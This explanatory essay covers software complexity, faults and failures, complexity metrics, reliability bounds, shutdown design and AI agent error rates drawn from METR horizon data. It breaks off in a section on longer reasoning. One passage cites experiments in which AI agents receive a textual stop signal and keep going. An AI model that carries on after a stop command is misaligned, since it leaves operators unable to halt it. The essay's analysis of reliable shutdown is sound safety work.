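# Software complexity, unexpected behaviour and reliable shutdown by users and operators

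## What complexity, unexpected behaviour and a shutdown mean

Software complexity is how much a program contains and how much its parts interact. A shutdown mechanism, or stop, ends a system's activity on command. It includes the control, the path the signal takes and the part that cuts off the action. Engineers have studied both complexity and stops for decades, mostly in separate trades. Programmers measured complexity to reduce defects, while the designers of reactors and machine tools built stops because their equipment could kill people. Both subjects apply to software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as an autopilot, a share-trading program or an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps).

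Flight software has grown fast. In a study of its complexity, NASA (2009) reported that the F-4A fighter carried 1,000 lines of code and the F-22 carried 1.7 million. Between 1960 and 2000, the share of functions that software provided to pilots of military aircraft rose from 8 to 80 per cent. This growth raises the questions of whether software misbehaves more often and less predictably as it grows, and how to build a way of stopping it that people can rely on when it does. Answering them requires a few precisely defined terms.

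### From fault to failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is a defect in the software or its design. It can lie dormant for years until some input or circumstance triggers it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system. A failure occurs only when the error affects the running system's external behaviour, so that it does something other than what its users required.

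Take an invented program that keeps a water tank full. Once a minute it works through three rules:

- If the pump is off and the level is below 20 per cent, switch the pump on and note the time.
- If the pump is on and the level is above 90 per cent, switch it off.
- If the pump is on, the level is not yet above 90 per cent and the pump has run for more than 30 minutes, the level sensor has probably stuck: switch the pump off, lock it off and sound an alarm.

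The fault is that the programmer stored the time as minutes since midnight and found the running time by subtraction. The limit works for a pump that starts at 14:00 (minute 840) and is still running at 14:31 (minute 871), because the program correctly calculates 31 minutes. But if the pump starts at 23:50 (minute 1,430) and is still running at 00:25 (minute 25), the program calculates 25 − 1,430 = −1,405 minutes instead of 35. On most such nights this error does no harm, because the sensor reports a full tank and the second rule switches the pump off. If the sensor sticks on a night when the pump started just before midnight, the limit never trips and the tank overflows.

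That coincidence may not occur for years, and an engineer who investigates the flood the next afternoon will find that the limit works. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults elusive. They hold that most faults left in large, complex software are of this kind, because triggering them depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

### Unexpected behaviour without a coding fault

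Even if the programmer corrects the subtraction, the tank can still overflow, because the 30-minute limit suited the old pump and the owner has since fitted one that fills the tank in 15 minutes. If the sensor sticks, the program follows its written requirements exactly and the floor floods. Avižienis and colleagues still count this as a failure, because they judge a system by what it is for rather than by the document that describes it. The fault is in the specification. They accept that people may dispute whether such an event is a failure, and may recognise it as one only from its consequences.

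Parts that each work correctly can also fail in combination. A second program might open a drain valve whenever the tank fills unusually fast, to guard against a burst main. When the new pump starts, the valve opens, and water runs through the tank until the time limit locks the pump off with the tank still almost empty, even though each program did what its designer wanted. Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that neither designers nor operators intended or foresaw, whether or not a coding fault caused it.

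*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) attributes the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket to specification and design errors in guidance software that its builders had reused from Ariane 4, much as the tank's owner kept the old limit with a new pump. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers knew that its touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. The program most likely treated that signal as touchdown and cut the engines while the craft was still above the ground.

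Easterbrook (2005) describes an interaction of the other kind, aboard Mars Pathfinder. A low-priority task that gathered weather data held a resource needed by the high-priority bus manager, which moved data around the spacecraft. A medium-priority communications task kept interrupting the weather task, so the bus manager had to wait for both. The testers had seen the problem a couple of times before launch, but they could not readily reproduce it and assumed it was a hardware glitch.

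The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* make the strong claim that software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements, such as wrong assumptions about how the controlled machine operates. Ariane 5 and the Polar Lander both fit this pattern. If the claim is even roughly right, it limits how much assurance testing can give, because a program that meets faulty requirements will pass tests based on them.

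### Measuring complexity

NASA defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify. This definition reflects why complexity matters but doesn't provide a way to measure it. The simplest measure is a count of the lines of code, which is easy to get but depends heavily on the programming language and how the programmer formats the code.

Cyclomatic complexity measures branching. In *Structured Testing*, Watson and McCabe (1996) draw a module (a single function or subroutine) as a diagram with a point for each statement and an arrow from each statement to any that can run next. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. If every decision has only two outcomes, this equals the number of decisions plus one.

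The tank program, if written economically, makes four decisions. It first checks whether the pump is off. If the pump is off, the program checks whether the level is below 20 per cent. If the pump is on, it checks whether the level is above 90 per cent and, if not, whether the pump has run for more than 30 minutes. Four decisions give a complexity of 5, so Watson and McCabe would ask for five tests, which here are enough to follow every route through the program. But at midday all five would pass even with the faulty subtraction still in place, so a program with a low complexity score and a full set of tests can still have faults in arithmetic and timing.

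A long module can have fewer branches than a short one. Watson and McCabe show a 282-line module with a complexity of 1, because it contains no decisions, and a 30-line module with a complexity of 28. They recommend limiting each module's complexity to 10 unless the programmer explains the exception in writing. Any such limit gives developers a reason to evade it. One developer reported a "modified" score, which divided the complexity by the number of branches in a multiway decision. The developer could then lower a module's score from 90 to 10 by adding a ten-way decision that did nothing.

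Neither measure covers coupling, the degree to which one part of a system depends on others. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use two terms that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the state of many others. The designers of air traffic control deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes harm. Coupling may be the most useful of these measures for anyone designing a stop, since it largely determines how much time a person has to use the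 stop.

### Fault counts, fault density and failure rates

People often confuse the number of faults in a program, the number of faults per thousand lines and the number of failures in use. A program can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose one program has 10,000 lines and ten faults, and another has a million lines and a hundred faults. The larger program has ten times as many faults but a tenth of the fault density, 0.1 per thousand lines against 1. An operator can't work out from either figure how often a program will fail. If a single fault in the small program is triggered every day, that program fails 365 times a year. If each fault in the large program is triggered once a century, it fails about once a year.

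The first two figures are also estimates, because nobody can count undiscovered faults. Holzmann, in *Software Safety*, estimates that 1 to 10 defects per thousand lines remain after testing with a good development process, and 0.1 to 1 with a great one. According to NASA's study, an exceptionally good process achieves at best the bottom of that range, one defect per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a million-line system would go into service with about a hundred defects, and NASA expects some of them to appear during the mission.

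Fenton complains in *Software Metrics* that companies still count the defects they find during development together with those that appear in operation. He calls only the operational ones "failures". The distinction matters because a small proportion of latent faults causes most failures, as he notes from research Adams published in 1984. A team could remove ninety out of a hundred faults and barely change the failure rate if those ninety were rarely triggered.

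Failures per hour or per year is the natural measure for software that runs all the time. A stop is idle nearly all the time, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The tank's time limit is a stop of this kind. The faulty subtraction makes it fail whenever the pump started at 23:29 or later, which covers 31 of the day's 1,440 minutes. Months of normal running would never reveal this fault, because the limit is needed only when a sensor sticks. If pump starts and stuck sensors are spread evenly over the day, the probability of failure on demand is 31/1,440, or about 2 per cent.

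### The links of a stop

To stop a misbehaving system, someone or something has to notice the misbehaviour, decide to end the system's activity and send a signal, and the signal has to end the activity. In the flooded pump room, a caretaker sees water under the door, judges that it is not rain, and presses a button that cuts the power to the motor. All four steps have to work, so even an excellent switch does little if the operator notices the problem too late. If each step works 95 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only about 81 times in 100.

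In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park define a kill switch as a device that immediately halts a running system once someone activates it, and they place that ability outside the process itself. In their experiments on AI agents, however, the signal is text that the agent reads. Such a stop can fail in delivery, when the signal never arrives, or in compliance, when it arrives and the agent carries on. Ordinary programs can have the same problem. If the caretaker's button only sends the control program a request to switch off the pump, it won't work when the program has frozen, whereas a button that cuts the power doesn't depend on the program's compliance.

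A program can stop while the action it started continues. If the tank program crashes while the pump is on, the relay stays closed and the water keeps rising. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word "shutdown" for an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it, and call the period of wrong or missing service after a failure an "outage".

The designer needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can be left without causing further harm. For the tank, this is "pump off". A fail-safe design moves the system into its safe state automatically when it loses power, signal or supervision. For example, a spring can open a relay unless the program keeps renewing its signal. Avižienis and colleagues use "fail-safe" more broadly, for any system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

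Some systems cannot quickly reach a state in which it is safe to stop. An airliner in flight has to keep flying until it lands, and a ventilator has to keep breathing for its patient. Whether a device is safe to switch off depends more on its use than on the device itself. A pump that is safe to switch off in another setting is dangerous to switch off during a fire if it supplies a sprinkler. Designers of such systems have to keep some part working, or hand over control, before they can stop the rest.

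A shutdown doesn't need a person at every step. On Pathfinder, a watchdog eventually detected that the bus manager had not run. A watchdog is a separate timer that forces a reset or stop if the main software fails to report in time. An automatic stop like this acts faster than any operator, but only on conditions that a designer anticipated. It can also miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the Polar Lander suggests how harmful a false alarm can be when the machine has to keep running. A person can respond to something nobody anticipated, if there is time to understand it.

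### Why the two questions belong together

The more often a system behaves unexpectedly, the more often its stop has to work. The expected number of times per year that the system misbehaves and the stop also fails is the number of demands on the stop per year multiplied by its probability of failure on demand. If the tank's sensor sticks twice a year and the time limit fails on 2 per cent of those occasions, the owner should expect a flood about once in 25 years. If a complex controller instead leaves the pump running twenty times a year, the same limit allows a flood every two or three years. A designer who cannot make the software misbehave less often has to make the stop correspondingly more reliable.

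Complexity can also make the shutdown mechanism itself less reliable. NASA's study found that fault-management software, the code that detects trouble and responds to it, is among the hardest to specify, design and test. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer-based control system, all the software problems came from the extra code that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Hardware added for safety can cause failures too. Dulac and colleagues describe the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

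The multiplication also assumes that whatever makes the system misbehave does not affect the stop. Complex designs easily violate this assumption. The tank's time limit runs in the same program as the rules that control the pump, and uses the same computer and clock. A crash with the pump on would leave the pump running and disable the limit that should turn it off.

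## Judging whether a more complex program will misbehave more

How often a stop control is needed depends on how often the software misbehaves, and a designer would like to estimate that before the software goes into service. Measuring complexity by counting lines or branches is not enough to do this. Researchers have compared such counts with fault records since the late 1970s. Large programs contain more faults than small ones, but the size of a module is a poor guide to whether it is faulty, and the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails.

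### Which modules contain the faults

In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (2000), Fenton and Ohlsson tested several common beliefs about faults on two releases of a telephone switching system. They randomly sampled 140 new or changed modules from one release and 246 from the next. For each module, they counted the faults found before release and those found afterwards, in tests on site and in the first year of operation.

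The faults were concentrated in few modules. A fifth of the modules contained about 60 per cent of the faults found before release. After release, a tenth of the modules contained all the faults found in the first release and 80 per cent of those found in the second. These modules were only somewhat larger than average. The fifth with most of the pre-release faults made up 30 per cent of the code, and the tenth with all the post-release faults in the first release made up 12 per cent.

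Most pre-release faults (93 per cent in one release and 77 per cent in the other) were in modules that had no faults after release. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary of the work by Fenton's own group, suggests that a high fault count before release is more likely to reflect thorough testing than poor quality. This would undermine much of the research on complexity measures, because most researchers had declared a measure valid if it correlated with faults found before release.

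Two later studies contradict this result. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects. Modules with no recorded faults after release had contained only 36, 29 and 13 per cent of the pre-release faults. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated it on five successive releases of an Ericsson mobile switching product and found between 2 and 26 per cent. The second study had records only from tests on site, not from live operation, but further faults could only have removed modules from the group with no recorded faults, which would have lowered these percentages.

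Nobody knows why the original system was different. The most likely reason is testing effort, since testers who examine a module closely find more of its faults early and leave fewer for later, but none of the three studies accounted for how much testing each module received. On present evidence, a team should suspect a module that did badly in testing unless the team knows that it was also tested far more than the others.

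The studies' findings on size are more consistent. In the five Ericsson releases, the correlation between a module's length and its total number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strongest relationship in any of the three studies explained about 40 per cent of the variation. The Ericsson figures may understate the effect of size, because Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only modules with at least one reported fault. If short modules are more often free of faults, leaving those out makes short modules look more fault-prone than they are.

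Size is more useful for estimating faults in a whole system than in a single module. Across the ten releases and projects in the three studies, testers and users found between 0.67 and 6.6 faults per thousand lines, a tenfold range. Across the five Ericsson releases, the range was only 1.7 to 4.3. A company that knows the fault density of its past releases can therefore estimate roughly how many faults a new release will contain, but not which modules they will be in.

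### The supposed optimal module size

Some researchers found that short modules had more faults per thousand lines than longer ones, and others found that very long modules also had high fault rates. Together, these findings suggested an ideal intermediate length. Galinac Grbac and colleagues report that in 2002 Khaled El Emam and others explained the pattern as an artefact of how fault rates are calculated.

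Fault density is faults divided by lines, so a graph of density against length has the number of lines on both axes. Suppose that every module in a system contains exactly two faults, whatever its length. A 100-line module then has a density of 20 faults per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line module has a density of 2. The graph falls steeply, which makes long modules look better made, although length has no effect on the number of faults.

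A manager who believed the graph might merge ten 100-line modules into one of 1,000 lines. The merged module would contain all twenty faults, so its fault density would still be 20 per thousand lines. The artefact accounts for the falling part of the curve. Very long modules may still have a high fault density for some real reason, but without the fall there is no optimal module length.

### Whether complexity adds anything to size

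Fenton and Ohlsson found that cyclomatic complexity, which measures branching, was no better than length at identifying faulty modules, even though complexity measures should reflect how hard code is to understand. They found weak support for a measure based on the number of signals a module exchanges with others, which is closer to coupling than to branching. Wilson (2011), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, quotes a larger study by Herraiz and Hassan of open-source C programs, in which all the complexity measures correlated so closely with lines of code that they added no information.

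Wilson was reviewing the work that had done most to raise this doubt, *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999). El Emam and colleagues studied a large telecommunications program written in C++, in which the basic unit is the class, a bundle of data and the functions that work on them. They calculated ten measures for each class, including how many other classes it was coupled to, and noted whether it contained a fault that had caused a failure in the field. When they analysed the measures one at a time, those that earlier researchers had endorsed were again associated with faults. None of these associations remained once they allowed for the size of each class.

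An invented set of 220 classes from their paper helps to explain how this can happen. Of the 110 highly coupled classes, 91 are faulty, against 19 of the 110 loosely coupled ones. Coupling looks very dangerous. But suppose that the classes divide by size as follows:

| Classes | Highly coupled and faulty | Loosely coupled and faulty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
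| Small | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Coupling makes no difference to how often classes are faulty among either large or small classes. Highly coupled classes are faulty more often overall only because most of them are large. Size is then a confounder, a third factor that produces an association between two others.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objects that a confounder must come before what it confounds, and that class size does not. Developers cannot measure a class's size any earlier than they can measure many of its other properties. He adds that including size in a statistical model with measures of those properties can make the model inconsistent.

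The order in which developers can take measurements doesn't settle which property causes which, but the objection has merit. Suppose a designer decides that a class must work with ten others. Each connection needs code, and the extra code brings extra faults, so coupling has caused faults by making the class larger. A comparison of classes of equal size would hide this effect and could produce exactly the figures in the table, so the figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The dispute matters to a designer deciding whether to remove dependencies, because removing them would reduce faults if Evanco is right about the causes but not if El Emam is. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict which classes are faulty, because length predicts as well as coupling does in either case.

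In *Does class size matter?* (2021), Tahir, Bennin and colleagues studied the same question in 23 systems. El Emam's study had used one system, with 174 classes. They tested how much size accounted for the association between each of seven measures and the number of defects, and repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data to check the result. Size consistently accounted for part of the association only for coupling between classes. For the other measures, the result varied from system to system. They also found signs that size changes how strongly fan-out, the number of other units that a class calls on, is associated with defects.

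These results weaken the general claim that complexity measures only reflect size, since in some systems size did not account for the association. They do not support treating coupling as a separate predictor, because size mattered more consistently for coupling than for any other measure. Tahir and colleagues recommend that researchers and development teams test the effect of size on their own data, which seems right given how much the 23 systems differed.

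A count of a class's direct connections misses chains of dependency, in which a change to one component affects another several steps away. MacCormack and Sturtevant, in *Technical Debt and System Architecture* (2016), measured coupling among more than 20,000 components in each of two systems of similar size. In both, the tightly coupled components at the centre took significantly more defect-related work than the loosely coupled ones at the edge. Defect-related work does not directly measure failures in service, and central components may attract more attention because so much depends on them.

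Complexity plausibly leads to mistakes by making a program harder to understand. El Emam and colleagues describe experiments in which programmers changed equivalent Java programs with different structures. They took longer when they had to trace more functions to understand the change. Dependencies probably matter in the same way, since a programmer who has to follow many of them is more likely to miss one.

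### How many conditions have to combine

Complexity might also produce failures through combinations of circumstances that no tester would think to try. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions had caused the failures in their data from several fields. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports on its page *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six interacting variables, and most involved only one or two. In one of its examples, a program fails when an altitude setting is zero and a volume is below 2.2.

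Testing every pair of settings is far more practical than testing every combination. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, but six well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of values for every pair of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which tests of all pairs could have identified between 50 and 97 per cent of the faults. Since such tests could miss as many as half the faults, testing pairs alone isn't enough.

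Large programs are harder to check than small ones, even if no failure needs more than six conditions. Ten settings can form 210 groups of six, while a hundred can form about 1.2 billion, so a rare combination has many more places to occur in a large program. The limit of six is also uncertain, because failure reports cover only combinations that have already happened and that somebody managed to diagnose. Faults that need seven conditions may exist but not yet have caused a failure.

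Testing every pair of conditions can also miss a failure that needs only two. In the water-tank program, the tank overflows if the sensor is stuck and the pump started shortly before midnight. A tester who tried every pair using start times of 9:00, 14:00 and 20:00 would miss this, because somebody has to think of midnight as a special value. Kuhn and colleagues also make an exception for software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. The priority problem on Mars Pathfinder was a failure of this sort, since it depended on the timing of three tasks.

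### From faults to failures

Even an exact count of faults would not give a program's failure rate, because faults differ so much in how often they cause failures. In data on large IBM software products that Edward Adams published in 1984, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Adams concluded that preventive repair helped mostly by removing a small number of frequently triggered faults, which users met early in the life of the code. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, the typical user of code that had already been used for some hundreds of months was better off repairing faults after they caused trouble than installing every available repair in advance.

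Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned the same idea into an upper limit on the failure rate. Their argument starts with a single fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, in software whose maintainers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. The chance that the fault is still there after T hours is the chance that nothing has triggered it, e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is the rate multiplied by the chance of survival:

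λ × e^(−λT)

This is small for a fault with a high rate, because the fault has almost certainly caused a failure and gone. It is also small for a fault with a very low rate, which survives but does little harm. The worst fault is in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives e^(−λT) × (1 − λT) = 0, so the maximum is at λ = 1/T. That is a fault expected to cause one failure in the period that has just passed. After 10,000 hours, three faults would compare like this:

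| Mean time between triggers | Chance that the fault survives | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

Substituting λ = 1/T into the formula gives 1/(eT), and no fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. If the program had N faults at the start of the T hours, its expected failure rate at the end is therefore at most

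N/(eT)

If a program begins with 100 faults and runs for 10,000 hours (nearly fourteen months without a break), the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which means an average of at least 272 hours between failures. If it begins with 200 faults, the limit doubles to 0.0074 per hour and the guaranteed average falls to 136 hours. The operator could restore the original figure by running the program for another 10,000 hours while correcting its faults.

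Doubling the number of faults doubles the limit, but it may not double the actual failure rate. The program reaches the limit only if every fault has the same, worst possible failure rate, and the rates of real faults vary widely. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates of the 100 faults were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the mean time between failures would be about 1,150 hours instead of 272. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic limit from evidence that failure rates follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale.

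### When the limit holds

The derivation assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, so each fault causes failures at a constant rate. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure and corrects its cause at once, and that removing one fault does not change the rates of the others. These assumptions often do not hold in practice. If a fault has to cause five failures before anyone finds it, the limit becomes five times as high. If nobody corrects anything, further use does not reduce the failure rate.

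When the way a program is used changes, it can fail as often as a new program, because it starts to run code that it has hardly run before. The limit should apply again once the software has spent long enough in all its modes of use. Bishop and Bloomfield found signs of this in records from telephone exchanges. The mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum, but it dropped after engineers installed exchanges at new sites. In two older sets of failure data, the mean time between failures varied widely, and in one of them it sometimes fell below the minimum. Much of their evidence came from widely used industrial systems, for which the assumptions are most likely to hold.

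Frequent updates are a serious problem because each new fault starts with no running time behind it. Suppose an update adds ten faults to the program that began with 100 and has run for 10,000 hours. A hundred hours later, the old faults still contribute at most about 0.0036 failures per hour, but the ten new ones can contribute up to 10/(2.718 × 100), or about 0.037, which is ten times as much. If a program gets such an update every week, its newest code never runs long enough for the limit to be reassuring.

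### Accidents without a single culprit

The limit adds up the contributions of separate faults. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who introduced the terms interactive complexity and tight coupling, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have accidents that no list of separate faults would predict. Small failures occur all the time in any large plant. Where interactive complexity is high, two or three can combine in a way that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand as it happens. Where coupling is also tight, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow concluded that such a system will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

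He also thought that the usual remedies conflict. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact in unforeseen ways, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so it needs strict procedures and central control. Safety devices also add parts and interactions, and at the Fermi reactor a safety feature blocked the coolant.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who specialises in the safety of software-controlled systems, accepts that complexity and coupling matter but not that accidents are inevitable. She, Dulac and Marais object that Perrow treats redundancy, the duplication of parts, as the only engineering method of preventing accidents. Redundancy does add complexity, and it does little against design errors because the duplicate usually has the same error. But engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the coupling, as the designers of air traffic control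 did by putting distance between aircraft.

Leveson seems right about design, because designers largely choose how interactively complex and tightly coupled a system is. An accident that is "normal" for one arrangement of parts may therefore be impossible in another. But Perrow's warning still applies to systems that nobody has simplified, and it fits well with the finding that a combination of two or three conditions is usually enough to cause a failure. His theory is much less useful for estimating how often accidents will happen, because it has no scale for complexity or coupling and would fit an accident every ten years as well as one every ten thousand.

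### What to infer from size, coupling and hours of use

Lines of code give a rough estimate of N, the number of faults at the start. A million-line program would have about 100 faults by NASA's figure for an exceptionally good development process, and between 1,000 and 10,000 by Holzmann's range for a good one. The quality of the process can therefore matter far more than a doubling in size. Fault densities from a team's own earlier releases, where available, are a better basis for the estimate, because figures from other companies may be wrong by a factor of ten.

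With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit of 0.0037 failures per hour is at most about 32 failures a year in continuous running. If every failure needed the stop, and the stop failed on 2 per cent of demands for unrelated reasons, the operator should expect no more than two unstopped failures every three years. Most failures are probably not dangerous enough to need a stop, so a designer who knows what proportion are can reduce the figure accordingly. A branching score would add little to this estimate, though a team can still use it to work out how many tests a module needs.

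Coupling is more useful for deciding where to look for interactions, and for judging how quickly a shutdown must take effect, than for estimating how often a program will fail. The statistical evidence that coupling causes faults independently of program size is weak, and there is no accepted formula for converting dependencies into failures per year.

Hours of use are the best evidence of the three, if someone has been recording failures and correcting their causes. A program that began with 100 faults must run for about 32 million hours, or 3,700 years, before the formula guarantees a mean of 100 years between failures. A thousand installations could accumulate those hours in less than four years, if the maker heard about every failure and corrected the fault in every copy. A one-off system or a new release has no such record, and testing can replace only a small part of it.

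The hours also have to come from the same kind of use. Years without an overflow with the water tank's old pump would be no evidence that the 30-minute limit was safe with the faster pump.

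## Estimating unexpected behaviour in AI models and agents

Counting lines of code reveals little about how an AI model will behave. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program that uses them to produce text is fairly short. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models from the Qwen3 family with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. These models share one architecture, so they can all run on much the same code, but the largest can carry out a simple task for far longer without a mistake.

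Counting faults also fails as a method for AI models, because developers can rarely trace a model's mistake to a few parameters and correct only those. They usually train the model further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate assumes that correcting one fault does not affect the others, so years of use with one version of a model are weak evidence about the next.

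Line counts are still a useful measure of complexity for an agent's harness, the ordinary program that runs the model, passes it information and executes the actions it requests. For the rest of the system, the useful measures are the size of the model, the length of the task, the number of tools the agent can use (such as email or a database search) and the number of agents working together.

### How errors compound over a task

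Suppose an agent has a probability p of making an error at each step. It completes n steps without an error with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Steps | Error rate of 1% per step | Error rate of 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, although it could handle tasks ten times as long.

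The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple exercise. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the largest Qwen3 model had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on.

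To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this weakness, and one of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in one turn. The risk per step therefore need not rise during a task. Agents can also correct themselves, for example by running a test and fixing the code that fails it. The formula is a reasonable first estimate, but the true failure rate may be higher or lower.

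### Testing the assumption of constant risk

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has data on much more realistic tasks. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This length is human working time, and agents usually finish much faster.

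Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

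so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes. It was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was at most 0.19. Blockchain.News is a weak source, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But other models show a similar gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

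Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce this gap even if the risk within each task were constant. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 per cent risk of failure per hour of human working time, and half are hard, with a 20 per cent risk:

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 hours | 98% | 63% | 80% |
| 10.4 hours | 90% | 10% | 50% |

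The 80% horizon is only a fifth of the 50% horizon because hard tasks pull the average success rate below 80% at short task lengths, while easy tasks keep it above 50% until the tasks are longer. METR's results suggest that real tasks of similar length do differ in difficulty like this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

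*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the curve of success rate against task length without assuming a risk of failure per minute. It treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's results than the ratio of about a third predicted by a constant risk per minute.

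The risk might also change during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped his earlier assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk probably falls. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion. Where the ratio is below a quarter, falling, constant and rising risk can all produce the same curve, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

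Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, running a task twice carries the same total risk as running a task twice as long once. In the invented example, the agent would succeed in both runs on half of the 5.2-hour tasks, and in a single run on half of the 10.4-hour tasks. The single task that matches the risk of two runs is less than twice as long if the risk rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls.

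Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of falling risk for any model. There was evidence of rising risk for the five most capable models in the older set of records and for most of the leading models in the newer set. However, none of those newer models showed rising risk when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the records. Designers should therefore allow for the possibility of rising risk, though it is far from established.

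The choice of statistical model affects horizon estimates most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant-risk model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the simple match model gives about 10 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both of Mythos's figures, gives about 4 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones. An operator who needs 99% reliability has to measure it on the agent's actual work.

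### Longer reasoning and larger models

Testers cannot tell from the error rate whether an agent makes the same mistake every time. An agent that always books the wrong day because it misreads a date format will probably fail its first test, but one that occasionally books a random day may pass several tests and then fail in use.

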